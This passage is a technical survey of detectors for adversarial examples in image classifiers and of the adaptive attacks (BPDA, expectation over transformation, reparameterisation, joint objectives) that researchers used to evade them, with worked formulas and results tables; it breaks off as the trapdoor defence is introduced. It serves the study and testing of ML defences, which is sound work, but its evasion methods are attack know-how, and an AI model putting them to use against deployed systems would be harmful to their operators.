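$$M(x) = \min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top S^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c).$$

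Suppose an input lies 4 units from the nearest average. The calculated distance is 1 if ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of 4 in that direction, and 64 if their standard deviation is 0.5. The calculation is equivalent to whitening the inner-layer values and then measuring ordinary squared distance. It assumes that each class forms a single cloud and that all the clouds have roughly the same shape.

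Any detector based on distance has trouble telling ordinary and adversarial inputs apart if they occupy the same region. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) plots the inner-layer values of both kinds of input and shows them overlapping within each label. The plots are two-dimensional, so points that overlap in them may still be apart in the full space, but the overlap is consistent with the CIFAR-10 result for kernel density. The paper's remedy is to train the network itself so that adversarial examples form their own clusters.

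### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues (2018) measured how an input's neighbours are spaced. Take a batch of ordinary images, and let $r_i(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour in the batch. With $k$ neighbours, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is approximately

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\log\frac{r_k(x)}{r_1(x)} + \log\frac{r_k(x)}{r_2(x)} + \dots + \log\frac{r_k(x)}{r_k(x)}}.$$

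If points fill a space of $d$ dimensions evenly, the number within a distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^d$, and the formula gives roughly $d$. With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID is about 1.7. With neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is about 12.5. A high LID means the nearest neighbour is almost as far away as the others, as happens when a point lies away from all of them.

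"Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality" reported that adversarial examples from existing attacks had much higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) than ordinary images. Its detector computes the LID at each layer of the network and uses a logistic regression trained on these values.

Athalye and colleagues tested two such detectors. Ma and colleagues had trained one on C&W examples, and Athalye's team trained the other on fast gradient sign examples. Both had detected examples from other attacks. Athalye's team then used an oblivious attack to make high-confidence adversarial examples, in which the wrong class leads by a wide margin.

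The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2% with an L-infinity budget of 0.015. The detector flagged 3% of the altered images and 2% of the unaltered ones, which is hardly better than guessing.

This may be because low-confidence examples stop near the boundary between two classes, where ordinary images are rare, while high-confidence ones end up among images of the wrong class. Athalye and colleagues left open whether a high LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks, but their own examples show that not all adversarial examples have one. Ma and colleagues had told Athalye's group that they intended LID as a tool for studying adversarial examples, not as a defence.

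The result also shows that a detector can pass a test on unseen attacks and still be unreliable. These detectors had passed such a test but failed when the attack's confidence changed.

### Disagreement under dropout and other changes

Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network, normally only during training. Feinman and colleagues also used it at test time, in a detector separate from their kernel density detector. They assumed that an ordinary image would keep its label whichever parts were off, while an adversarial example's label would depend on a more fragile combination of parts.

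The detector runs the network $L$ times on the same input with different random choices. If $F_r(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from run $r$, the uncertainty is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\right\|^2,$$

which is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. If every run gives the same probabilities, $U$ is 0. If a network with two classes gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in half the runs and 0.7 and 0.3 in the other half, $U$ is 0.02. Carlini and Wagner used 0.02 as the threshold on MNIST, with 30 runs per image. They found that the number of runs made little difference above 20.

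On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of fast gradient sign and JSMA examples with less than 1% false positives. It caught 75% of C&W examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, whereas most detectors in the survey did worse on CIFAR-10. It was the hardest of the ten to evade with an adaptive attack, though Carlini and Wagner still evaded it.

Other detectors change the input instead of the network, as feature squeezing does. Li and Li proposed replacing each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 square around it. Carlini and Wagner found that this blurring corrected the label of 80% of low-confidence C&W examples. An attacker had to change the image about three times as much to produce high-confidence examples that survived the blur.

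Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a decoder to reconstruct an MNIST image from a short summary of it and the classifier's logits, then compared the reconstruction with the original. If the image shows a 3 but the logits favour a 7, the decoder's inputs conflict and the reconstruction is worse. The average difference between image and reconstruction separated adversarial from ordinary images with an area under the ROC curve of 0.962, on examples from an attack with many small steps.

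### Traits of an attack and traits of adversarial examples

An attack's stopping rule can create a trait that looks like a property of adversarial examples. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe a simple case. Some attacks stop once the network gives the wrong class a probability of about 50%, while the network is usually much more confident about ordinary images. One can measure this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the ten class probabilities $p_i$ from equal probabilities,

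$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log(10\,p_i).$$

If one class has a probability of 0.99 and the others share the rest equally, the result is 2.22. If the top class has only 0.5, the result is 0.51. A threshold between the two would catch every attack that stops at 50%, but the low score comes from the decision to stop there. An attacker who runs the search for longer would evade the detector, even without knowing it exists.

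The same reasoning applies to much better detectors. A detection rate measured on one attack covers only the inputs that attack produces with its particular step size, confidence and choice of pixels, but a claim of robustness covers every input within the budget, including many the attack would never produce. Supporting that claim requires a reason why every adversarial input within the budget must have the trait the detector looks for, and none of the designs above came with a proof of this.

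Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested combining several detectors, so that if an attacker removed one trait from an adversarial input, it would still show another. This may force the attacker to make larger changes to the input. However, Athalye and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, noted that combined defences are usually not much stronger than the strongest one alone.

Before building a detector on some trait, a designer can at least vary the attack's size, confidence and method, and check whether the trait remains. Finding out what causes the trait also helps. A detector based on principal components had a perfect area under the ROC curve of 1.0 on MNIST, and Carlini and Wagner found its fault only when they asked which pixels were responsible. After examining all ten detectors, they concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from ordinary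 images.

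## Finding out whether the detector hides its gradients

A gradient attack can fail against a detector because the detector accepts no adversarial example within the budget. It can also fail because of gradient masking, where the detector accepts many such examples but the gradients don't lead to them. The measured detection rate can be the same in both cases.

A network can develop gradient masking in training, for instance by learning gradients that point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by a defence's design, whether intended or not. To evade a detector, an attacker usually needs the gradient of the detector's score as well as that of the classifier's loss. A single operation that hides the detector's gradient can therefore stop a standard attack, even if the classifier's gradients are useful.

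### Where the gradient gets lost

Software computes a gradient by the chain rule, multiplying the derivatives of all the operations between a pixel and the loss. If one of these derivatives is zero, the product is zero. Athalye and colleagues describe three kinds of obfuscated gradients: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. A detector's final decision has no useful gradient because it jumps from "accept" to "reject" at the threshold and is constant everywhere else. An attacker with white-box access can use the score from before the threshold instead. Rounding deeper inside a detector causes the same problem. In detectors that use nearest-neighbour lookups, such as LID, the distance to the nearest training images has a gradient, but it is valid only while the same images remain the nearest. Unstable arithmetic can also shatter a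 gradient. Tramèr and colleagues found a classifier that applied log(exp(y)) to its outputs, which mathematically equals y but gives unstable gradients on a computer. Removing this step broke the defence.

Stochastic gradients come from random choices at test time, such as dropout or added noise. Each run gives a different gradient, so a step that helps the attack in one run may hurt it in the next.

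Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. A detector might, for instance, run an optimisation loop to find the closest image that a generative model can produce, and reject inputs that are far from it. Differentiating through 200 rounds of the loop means multiplying 200 factors. The product is about $7 \times 10^{-10}$ if each factor is 0.9, and about 190 million if each is 1.1.

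Saturated probabilities can make a gradient vanish even when the computation has no loop. If the logits of two classes differ by 20, the losing class has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, and the derivative of either probability with respect to the difference is just as small. In 32-bit arithmetic the winning probability rounds to exactly 1, so the computed derivative may be exactly 0. PGD with an L-infinity budget uses only the sign of the gradient, so it works with tiny gradients but not with zeros.

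### How feature squeezing works

Feature squeezing, the detector that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2017, contains an operation whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. To reduce an image to $b$ bits per colour channel, the detector computes

$$q_b(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^b-1)\,x\big)}{2^b-1}$$

for every pixel value. With one bit, each pixel becomes black or white. The detector also makes a blurred copy with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. For colour images it adds a third copy, made by averaging similar patches from a wider area.

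The classifier runs on the original and on every copy. If $F(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for the original and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the squeezed copies, the score is

$$s(x) = \max_j \|F(x) - F(x_j)\|_1,$$

where the L1 distance $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences. The score is 0 if all outputs agree and 2 if the classifier is certain of one class for the original and of another for a copy. If the probabilities of "3" and "7" change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 1.4.

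Xu and colleagues chose each threshold so that at most 5% of a set of ordinary images scored above it. The thresholds were 0.0029 on MNIST and 1.1402 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 threshold is high enough that the detector still accepts an image when squeezing lowers the top class's probability from 1 to 0.5, which gives a score of 1.

Some of the protection from rounding is real. One-bit rounding keeps a pixel below 0.2 black even if an attacker raises it by 0.3, and most MNIST pixels are close to black or white. But rounding can also magnify a change. Xu and colleagues describe an image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51. It looks plain grey to a person, but one-bit rounding can turn it into any black-and-white picture. They therefore advise against using rounding alone as a defence, and note that their full detector would easily catch this image.

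### BPDA on one pixel

Suppose a detector rounds pixels to eight levels, or three bits, and one pixel has the value 0.40. Multiplying by 7 gives 2.8, which rounds to 3, so the pixel becomes 3/7, or about 0.4286. Every value between about 0.357 and 0.5 gives the same result, so a tiny change to the pixel has no effect and the derivative of the rounding is 0. If the loss has a slope of 2 at the rounded value, its gradient with respect to the original pixel is 2 × 0 = 0, and PGD doesn't change the pixel.

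Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, computes the output with the real rounding but the gradient with a smooth substitute. Rounding to eight levels changes a pixel only slightly, so the identity function, $g(x) = x$, is a reasonable substitute. Its derivative is 1, so the gradient becomes 2 × 1 = 2. With a step size of 0.03, PGD now moves the pixel to 0.43, 0.46, 0.49 and 0.52. The classifier still receives 0.4286 after three steps, but after the fourth, 0.52 × 7 = 3.64 rounds to 4 and it receives 0.5714.

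For a whole image $\hat{x}$ and any preprocessing step $q$ that changes it only slightly, the approximation is

$$\nabla_x L(q(x))\,\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x L(x)\,\Big|_{x=q(\hat{x})}.$$

In other words, the attacker takes the gradient at the processed image and applies it to the unprocessed one.

BPDA does not remove the real protection that rounding provides. With a budget of 0.03, the pixel in the example can only range from 0.37 to 0.43, so its rounded value never changes. The attacker has to use pixels that start closer to a rounding boundary.

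The identity function is a poor substitute for an operation that changes its input a lot. Thermometer encoding, a defence for classifiers, turns each pixel into a string of bits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual rise, but only when computing the gradient. Using the substitute to compute the output as well made the attack many times weaker. Against PixelDefend, which cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it, using a substitute for both did not work at all. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an ordinary gradient attack, because each step is only roughly in the right direction.

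### How attackers passed feature squeezing

The first adaptive attack on feature squeezing came before BPDA. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran a version of the C&W attack and checked after every step whether the rounded image was adversarial. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original. The attack worked on every image they tried, even with one-bit rounding on MNIST, which raised the average L2 distance from 1.38 to 3.86. On CIFAR-10, three-bit rounding raised the distance from 0.214 to 0.945. The recommended median filters did not increase the distance on either data set.

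These results are for single squeezers. To evade the complete detector, He and colleagues also had to keep the classifier's output on the input close to its outputs on the squeezed copies. They found this not much harder than defeating rounding alone.

Xu and colleagues disagreed. They ran the same attack on MNIST with their own classifier and a much stricter threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The success rate for untargeted attacks fell from 100% to 68%, and when they limited each pixel's change to 0.3, it fell to 1%. However, they got the 1% figure by running the attack without a limit and then clipping its changes. An attack that searches within the limit from the start might succeed more often.

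Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, showed that attackers could evade the detector without knowing about it. They ran oblivious C&W attacks with higher values of κ, the confidence setting, on 100 images from each data set. On MNIST, the share of untargeted attacks that passed the detector rose from 0% at κ = 10, the value used in the original tests, to 87% at κ = 40. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose from 32% at κ = 10 to 100% at κ = 70. This is probably because a high-confidence example keeps its wrong label after squeezing, so the outputs agree and the score is low. Masked gradients can't stop such an attack, since it never uses the detector's gradients.

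The changes were large, however. At these settings, the most altered pixel changed by 0.83 on average on MNIST and by 0.24 on CIFAR-10. An iterated fast gradient sign attack needed a maximum change of only 0.07 (about 18/255) on CIFAR-10, but 0.9 on MNIST. Sharma and Chen considered most of their examples visually close to the originals, though not those from the fast gradient sign attack on MNIST. Their results refute the claim that feature squeezing detects C&W examples in general, but don't settle whether it withstands L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST.

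### Averaging over random choices

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with stochastic gradients. If $L_r(x)$ is the loss for one random choice $r$, the attacker tries to raise the average loss over all choices and estimates its gradient from $n$ samples:

$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_r[L_r(x)] = \mathbb{E}_r[\nabla_x L_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L_{r_i}(x).$$

Suppose a detector adds random noise, and the slope for one pixel is +3 in half the runs and −1 in the other half. The average slope is +1, so the attacker should raise the pixel's value. An attacker who relies on one run moves it the wrong way half the time. Averaging over 10 runs reduces this to about 5% of the time, and averaging over 25 runs reduces it to less than 1%.

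Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a classifier that randomly switches off some of its internal values to 0%, using 10 samples per step and an L-infinity budget of 0.031. Another team had proposed a classifier that randomly resizes and pads each image, and considered an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced that classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

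Averaging gradients does not help if they are all zero. Xu and colleagues suggested drawing the cutoff for one-bit rounding at random instead of fixing it at 0.5, but the derivative is still 0 for almost every cutoff. An attacker can instead combine EOT with BPDA, as Athalye's team did against image quilting, which rebuilds an image from patches of other images and is both random and non-differentiable.

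In the MNIST experiment on feature squeezing, the random cutoff reduced the success rate of the untargeted attack from 68% to 17%. An attack designed for three cutoffs at once (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6) succeeded 46.5% of the time, but it made larger changes that left many images unrecognisable. Accounting for the randomness with only three cutoffs therefore removed most of the apparent gain.

### Avoiding an inner loop

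If a defence passes its input through a long optimisation loop $g$ before classifying it, an attacker can try reparameterisation, which means searching only among inputs that the loop leaves unchanged. The attacker writes $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$, and follows the gradient with respect to $z$ without differentiating through the loop.

For example, suppose a loop turns every two-pixel image into the closest image with two equal pixels. The attacker sets $h(z) = (z, z)$. If the loss has a slope of 2 for one pixel and −1 for the other, its slope with respect to $z$ is 2 − 1 = 1, so the attacker raises both pixels together. A detector that measures how far the loop moves an input would find no movement.

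Real loops may be less exact. Defense-GAN, a classifier for MNIST, uses a loop to replace each input with a similar image from a generative model. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images that the model could produce. A perfect loop would have left these unchanged, but the actual loop altered them enough to interfere with the attack. The researchers then used BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of images.

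### Estimating slopes from outputs

An attacker can also estimate a slope without any derivatives, by changing one pixel and comparing the outputs. The finite-difference estimate for pixel $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} \approx \frac{L(x+he_j)-L(x-he_j)}{2h},$$

where $e_j$ is an image with a 1 at pixel $j$ and 0 everywhere else.

The estimated slope of the rounding depends on the distance $h$. For the pixel at 0.40 with eight levels, $h = 0.01$ gives a slope of zero, since both 0.39 and 0.41 round to 0.4286. With $h = 0.05$, 0.45 still rounds to 0.4286 but 0.35 rounds to 0.2857, so the estimated slope is 0.1429 / 0.10 = 1.43. This is not far from the slope of 1 that BPDA substitutes.

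Estimating a gradient by finite differences is slow because it takes two evaluations for every pixel value, or 1,568 for an MNIST image and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. But an evaluator can check a few pixels quickly. If the software computes a slope of 0 where finite differences over a distance similar to the perturbation budget give 1.43, something is masking the gradient. The same check can reveal a gradient with the wrong sign.

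### k-Winners-Take-All, a classifier built to mask gradients

Most designers obfuscate gradients by accident, but Xiao and colleagues did it on purpose in k-Winners-Take-All (2020), a classifier with no detector. Each layer keeps its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. If $k = 1$ and a layer computes 2.00 and 1.99, it passes on 2.00 and 0. Raising the smaller value by 0.02 changes the output to 0 and 2.01. A tiny change to an image can therefore make the network's output jump, while the gradient describes how the output changes only within the small region before the next jump.

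On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, Xiao and colleagues reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinary network and 50.0% for one with adversarial training. They also tried adversarial examples made on an independently trained copy, which they believed was the strongest possible attack without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because networks with the same architecture can still differ greatly internally, and such transferred attacks are often weak.

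They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated heavily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the output along a random direction and found plateaus separated by jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1%. Their final attack took 100 steps, each using the average gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image, with noise of standard deviation 8/255. It reduced accuracy from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the other. They describe this as estimating gradients from finite differences over a larger region, but their formula averages ordinary gradients, much like EOT with noise that the attacker adds.

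The final figure of 0.16% is far below what adversarial training achieves on its own. The masking hid the network's weaknesses and probably also spoiled the training, because adversarial training needs an attack that works.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients succeeds more often than one with white-box access.
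- An attack with an unlimited budget does not always succeed.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points within the budget, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not lead to more successful attacks.

Each of these should be impossible if the attacks work properly. For example, an attacker with white-box access can always ignore the gradients, so the best white-box attack is at least as good as the best attack without them. But for thermometer encoding with adversarial training, the white-box attack in its original paper left 80% accuracy, while adversarial examples made on another network reduced this to 67%.

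The large-budget test needs a larger budget for a detector than for a classifier that must label every image. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into plain grey, so a classifier that must label ten equally common digits can't exceed 10% accuracy. A detector, however, may reject the grey image. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace a 3 with an ordinary 7, which the detector should accept. If robust accuracy with rejection is still above zero at this budget, the attack is too weak or the detector rejects too many ordinary images.

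To see how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training. The table gives the results for four of the seven, all classifiers.

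| Classifier | Source of the problem | Accuracy under its authors' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Pixels become strings of bits | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Random choices | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Long search with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Input transformations such as quilting, ImageNet | Non-differentiable steps and random choices | over 60% | 0% |

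Only the LID-based defense among the seven was a detector, and Athalye's team evaded it with an oblivious attack that did not use its gradients. Their survey is therefore strong evidence about classifiers. For detectors, the argument rests mainly on many of them containing the same operations, such as rounding, random noise and inner loops.

### A defence that showed none of the signs

Other researchers used the five signs as a test, and claimed that a defence did not rely on obfuscated gradients if it showed none of them. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample to the claim.

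Popovic and colleagues chose Parametric Noise Injection, a classifier that adds random noise to its weights or inner values and learns during training how much to add. The paper that introduced it had reported that it showed none of the five signs. They adversarially trained networks with and without the noise, then attacked them with 10 steps of PGD and five restarts. They repeated the attack on the noisy networks with EOT, averaging 25 gradients per step for ResNet-50, a standard image network, and five for DeiT-S, a transformer. The table shows the accuracy of the version that uses one noise level for each layer's weights.

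| Network | Budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 classes | 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| | 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 1,000 classes | 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| | 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to help, but with EOT, every noisy network did worse than the same network without noise. The remaining accuracy probably came from adversarial training.

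The noise may have been too mild for the checklist to detect. The checklist mostly compares one attack with another, and the noise weakened both PGD and the one-step attack without changing their order. A single noisy gradient still pointed roughly in the right direction, so PGD did better than the one-step attack, as it should. For ResNet-50 at 2/255, the noisy network kept 77.60% accuracy against the one-step attack and 70.26% against PGD.

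The counterexample is slightly incomplete, because Popovic and colleagues relied on the original paper's report that the defence passed the test and did not repeat all five checks on their own larger networks. They still seem right to conclude that a warning sign is good evidence of a problem, but that its absence does not rule one out. They recommend adding an attack with EOT to the test, and caution that even this may miss some cases.

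### Four versions of SABRE

SABRE, which Diallo and Patras presented at a leading security conference in 2024, filters an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. It rejects nothing, so it is not a detector, but like feature squeezing it relies on processing the input. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) broke four successive versions of SABRE's code, each with a different fault.

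The published results already contained warning signs. On a set of spoken commands, SABRE was 83.57% accurate without an attack and 95.68% accurate under 20 steps of PGD. On MNIST, it supposedly kept over 60% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, but no classifier can exceed 10% at that budget, as Carlini pointed out in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. The SABRE team replied that their filter also removes noise from ordinary inputs and that an attack might not find the changes that are possible in theory. Carlini answered that leaving the input alone would then be a stronger attack than any they had tried.

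The fault in the original code was an unnecessary use of BPDA. SABRE's filter was differentiable, but the evaluation replaced its gradient with that of the identity function, which was much less useful. When Carlini removed the replacement and ran 100 steps of PGD, accuracy fell to 0% on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. BPDA can thus cause gradient masking if the substitute is worse than the real gradient.

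The authors then added a rounding step that the paper had not described, with a formula meant to make it differentiable. Leaving out a scale factor, the formula gives

$$\lfloor x \rfloor + s - ex,$$

where $\lfloor x \rfloor$ is $x$ rounded down, $s$ is 0 or 1 and $e$ is a small positive number. Between jumps, the slope is $-e$. The real trend is upwards, so the gradient points the wrong way. Since PGD uses only the sign, even a tiny negative slope sends the attacker a full step in the wrong direction. Carlini applied BPDA to the rounding, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, although he had to train that model himself with the authors' code. On MNIST, where the step made every pixel black or white, it succeeded on only 21%. This again suggests that one-bit rounding gives some real protection on MNIST, but earlier work had reported a success rate of just 13% against rounding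 alone.

As in the one-pixel example, the third version rounded the filter's input to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero. PGD could not change the input, so SABRE appeared to be 90% accurate on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 0% when Carlini removed the rounding during the attack and restored it for the final test.

In the fourth version, the SABRE authors removed all the rounding. PGD now raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of each step and lowered it to 4%. He did not establish why the gradients pointed backwards. The authors had accepted that his first attack worked, but by his account they were unwilling to check the adversarial examples he sent them for the last version.

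## Attacking the classifier and the detector together

An attack can fail even when every gradient is available and correct. The attacker needs an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts, and a step towards one of these conditions often undoes progress towards the other. Success then depends largely on the objective, the quantity that the attacker tries to reduce. In 2017, the dropout detector caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first white-box attack on it. Their attack with a different objective evaded it 98% of the time.

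### Why a second condition makes the search harder

Gradient descent can't directly enforce the condition "causes an error", because the images that a network mislabels form an irregular set, and no simple formula gives the nearest mislabelled image. PGD avoids this problem by optimising the error and enforcing only the perturbation budget.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that this is not enough when there is a detector. If the attacker optimises only one condition, the other remains as an irregular constraint, and no operation like clipping returns an image to the set that the detector accepts. The objective therefore has to include both conditions.

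A poor objective leads to a problem called perturbation waste. Suppose the detector rejects any image with a score above 0. An attack lowers the score to −5, but the classifier still gives the correct label. Lowering the score from 0 to −5 gained nothing, and it used up part of the perturbation budget that the attacker needed to fool the classifier.

Fooling the classifier and evading the detector can be conflicting goals on almost every image. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured this conflict for a CIFAR-10 detector that checks whether the values of a network's inner layers are consistent with each other. On 1,000 adversarial examples from PGD, they compared the gradient that promotes misclassification with the one that lowers the detector's inner-layer score. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which ranges from 1 for the same direction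 to −1 for opposite directions, had a median of −0.762 and was negative for 99.8% of the images.

### Treating "adversarial" as one more class

An attacker can combine the classifier and the detector into a single network. Grosse and colleagues' detector already has this form, since its classifier includes an extra class for adversarial inputs. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran the C&W attack on it directly, with an ordinary class as the target. The attack always succeeded, and the mean L2 distance on MNIST rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

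Gong and colleagues used a separate network as their detector, so Carlini and Wagner defined a function $G$ that combines the two. Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the classifier's logit for class $i$, out of $N$ classes, and let $Z_D(x)$ be the detector's logit, which is positive if the detector rejects the input. The first $N$ entries of $G$ are the classifier's logits, unchanged. One further entry stands for the class "adversarial":

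$$G(x)_{N+1} = \big(1 + Z_D(x)\big)\,\max_{j \le N} Z_F(x)_j.$$

If the detector rejects $x$, the last entry is the largest and $G$ outputs "adversarial". Otherwise, $G$ outputs the classifier's label. (This assumes that the classifier's highest logit is positive.) The attacker then runs the C&W attack on $G$ as if its entries were the logits of an ordinary network.

For example, suppose an attacker wants a 3 classified as a 7. At some point in the search, the logits are 8 for "3" and 5 for "7", and the detector's logit is 0.5. The extra entry is 1.5 × 8 = 12, so the C&W loss is 12 − 5 = 7. Later, the logits are 6 for "3" and 8 for "7", and the detector's logit is 0.25. The classifier now makes the desired error, but the extra entry is 10, so the loss is still 2. Once the detector's logit falls to −0.1, the extra entry is 7.2, which is less than 8, so the input is classified as a 7 and the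 detector doesn't flag it.

Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it is mostly linear, so one value of the C&W attack's constant $c$ can work for the whole search. Multiplying by the highest logit keeps the extra entry at a similar scale to the others.

The attack on $G$ always succeeded against Gong's detector, at a mean distance of 2.31 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the distance rose by less than 5% for both this detector and the extra class. Against Metzen and colleagues' inner-layer detector, it rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the changes to the images were still too small to see.

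Carlini and Wagner evaded two other detectors in the survey without a combined objective. One blurs the image with a 3 × 3 average, which is equivalent to adding a fixed layer at the start of the network, so they attacked the network with that layer included. The mean distance did not increase. The other flags unusual weight on the last principal components, so they changed only the first components.

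### Adding the losses, in one phase or two

The most common objective is a weighted sum. Let $L(x')$ be a loss that is low when the classifier outputs the target class $t$, and let $g(x')$ be the detector's score, which is low for inputs that look ordinary. The attacker minimises

$$L(x') + \lambda\, g(x')$$

within the budget, where λ sets the importance of evading the detector.

Carlini and Wagner used a sum of this kind against the kernel density detector, which rejects inputs that lie far from the training images of their predicted class. They minimised

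$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell_2(x')\big), \qquad \ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - m,\; 0\big),$$

where ℓ is the usual C&W loss and $m$ is the median of $-\log \mathrm{KDE}$ on the training set. The second loss reaches zero once the input has a higher density than half the training images, so the search doesn't waste changes on raising the density further. The logarithm keeps the loss on a manageable scale. A training image at distance σ adds about 3,000 times as much to the density as one at distance 3σ, but the logarithms of the two contributions differ by only 8.

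They ran this attack in two phases, so they could use a different value of $c$ in each. First, they used the ordinary C&W attack to find an adversarial example, which the detector would typically reject. They then started from that image and minimised the combined objective until the detector accepted the result. To save time, they computed the density from 100 random training images instead of the whole set.

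The mean distance on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 3.81, a level at which people begin to notice the changes. No such attack was necessary on CIFAR-10 because the detector had already failed there against an oblivious attack.

### The scale of the loss and the dropout detector

The dropout detector runs the network many times with random parts switched off and rejects an input if its uncertainty $U(x)$, the variance of the class probabilities, exceeds a threshold τ. Carlini and Wagner first adapted $G$ by replacing the detector's logit with $U(x) - \tau$, so that the extra entry became

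$$(1 + U(x) - \tau)\cdot \max_j Z(x)_j.$$

This has the right sign on each side of the threshold, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples.

They traced the failure to the size of the gradients. The uncertainty depends on probabilities instead of logits, and the gradients of probabilities vary so much that no single value of $c$ works for the whole search.

Their second objective left out $U$ altogether. They fixed $K$ random choices of which parts to switch off, which gave $K$ ordinary networks with logits $Z_1, \dots, Z_K$, and added up the C&W losses:

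$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x').$$

If all these networks classify the input as the target class, a new random one probably will too, and the outputs should vary little. This sum resembles expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over a defence's random choices.

The new attack succeeded 98% of the time, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because the attack also replaced the condition "low variance" with "every network outputs the target". Networks that all output the target can still vary enough in their probabilities for the detector to reject the input. Still, agreement on the target was usually enough to evade the detector, and a loss based on logits gave the attacker a useful gradient throughout the search.

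The table shows the mean L2 distances for the five detectors that needed a C&W attack on a joint or modified objective.

| Detector | Data | Objective | Distance without detector | Distance with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | C&W attack on the extended network | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | MNIST | Function $G$ | 2.05 | 2.31 |
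| Inner-layer network (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | Function $G$ | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | Sum of losses, in two phases | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | Sum over sampled networks | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | Sum over sampled networks | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only detector in their survey that was "not completely broken". An adversarial example has to fool almost every random version of the network, which they found nearly as hard as fooling a separately trained network that the attacker can't see. They said dropout required the largest change of any detector on MNIST, a distance of 3.68, although their own figure for kernel density is slightly higher. On CIFAR-10, dropout made the necessary change about five times as large, but people still couldn't see it, so dropout made attacks harder without preventing them.

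### Trapdoors

A weighted sum works only if the attacker finds a suitable weight, and the range of suitable weights can be narrow. It was narrow for the trapdoor detector, or honeypot defence, which Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*.

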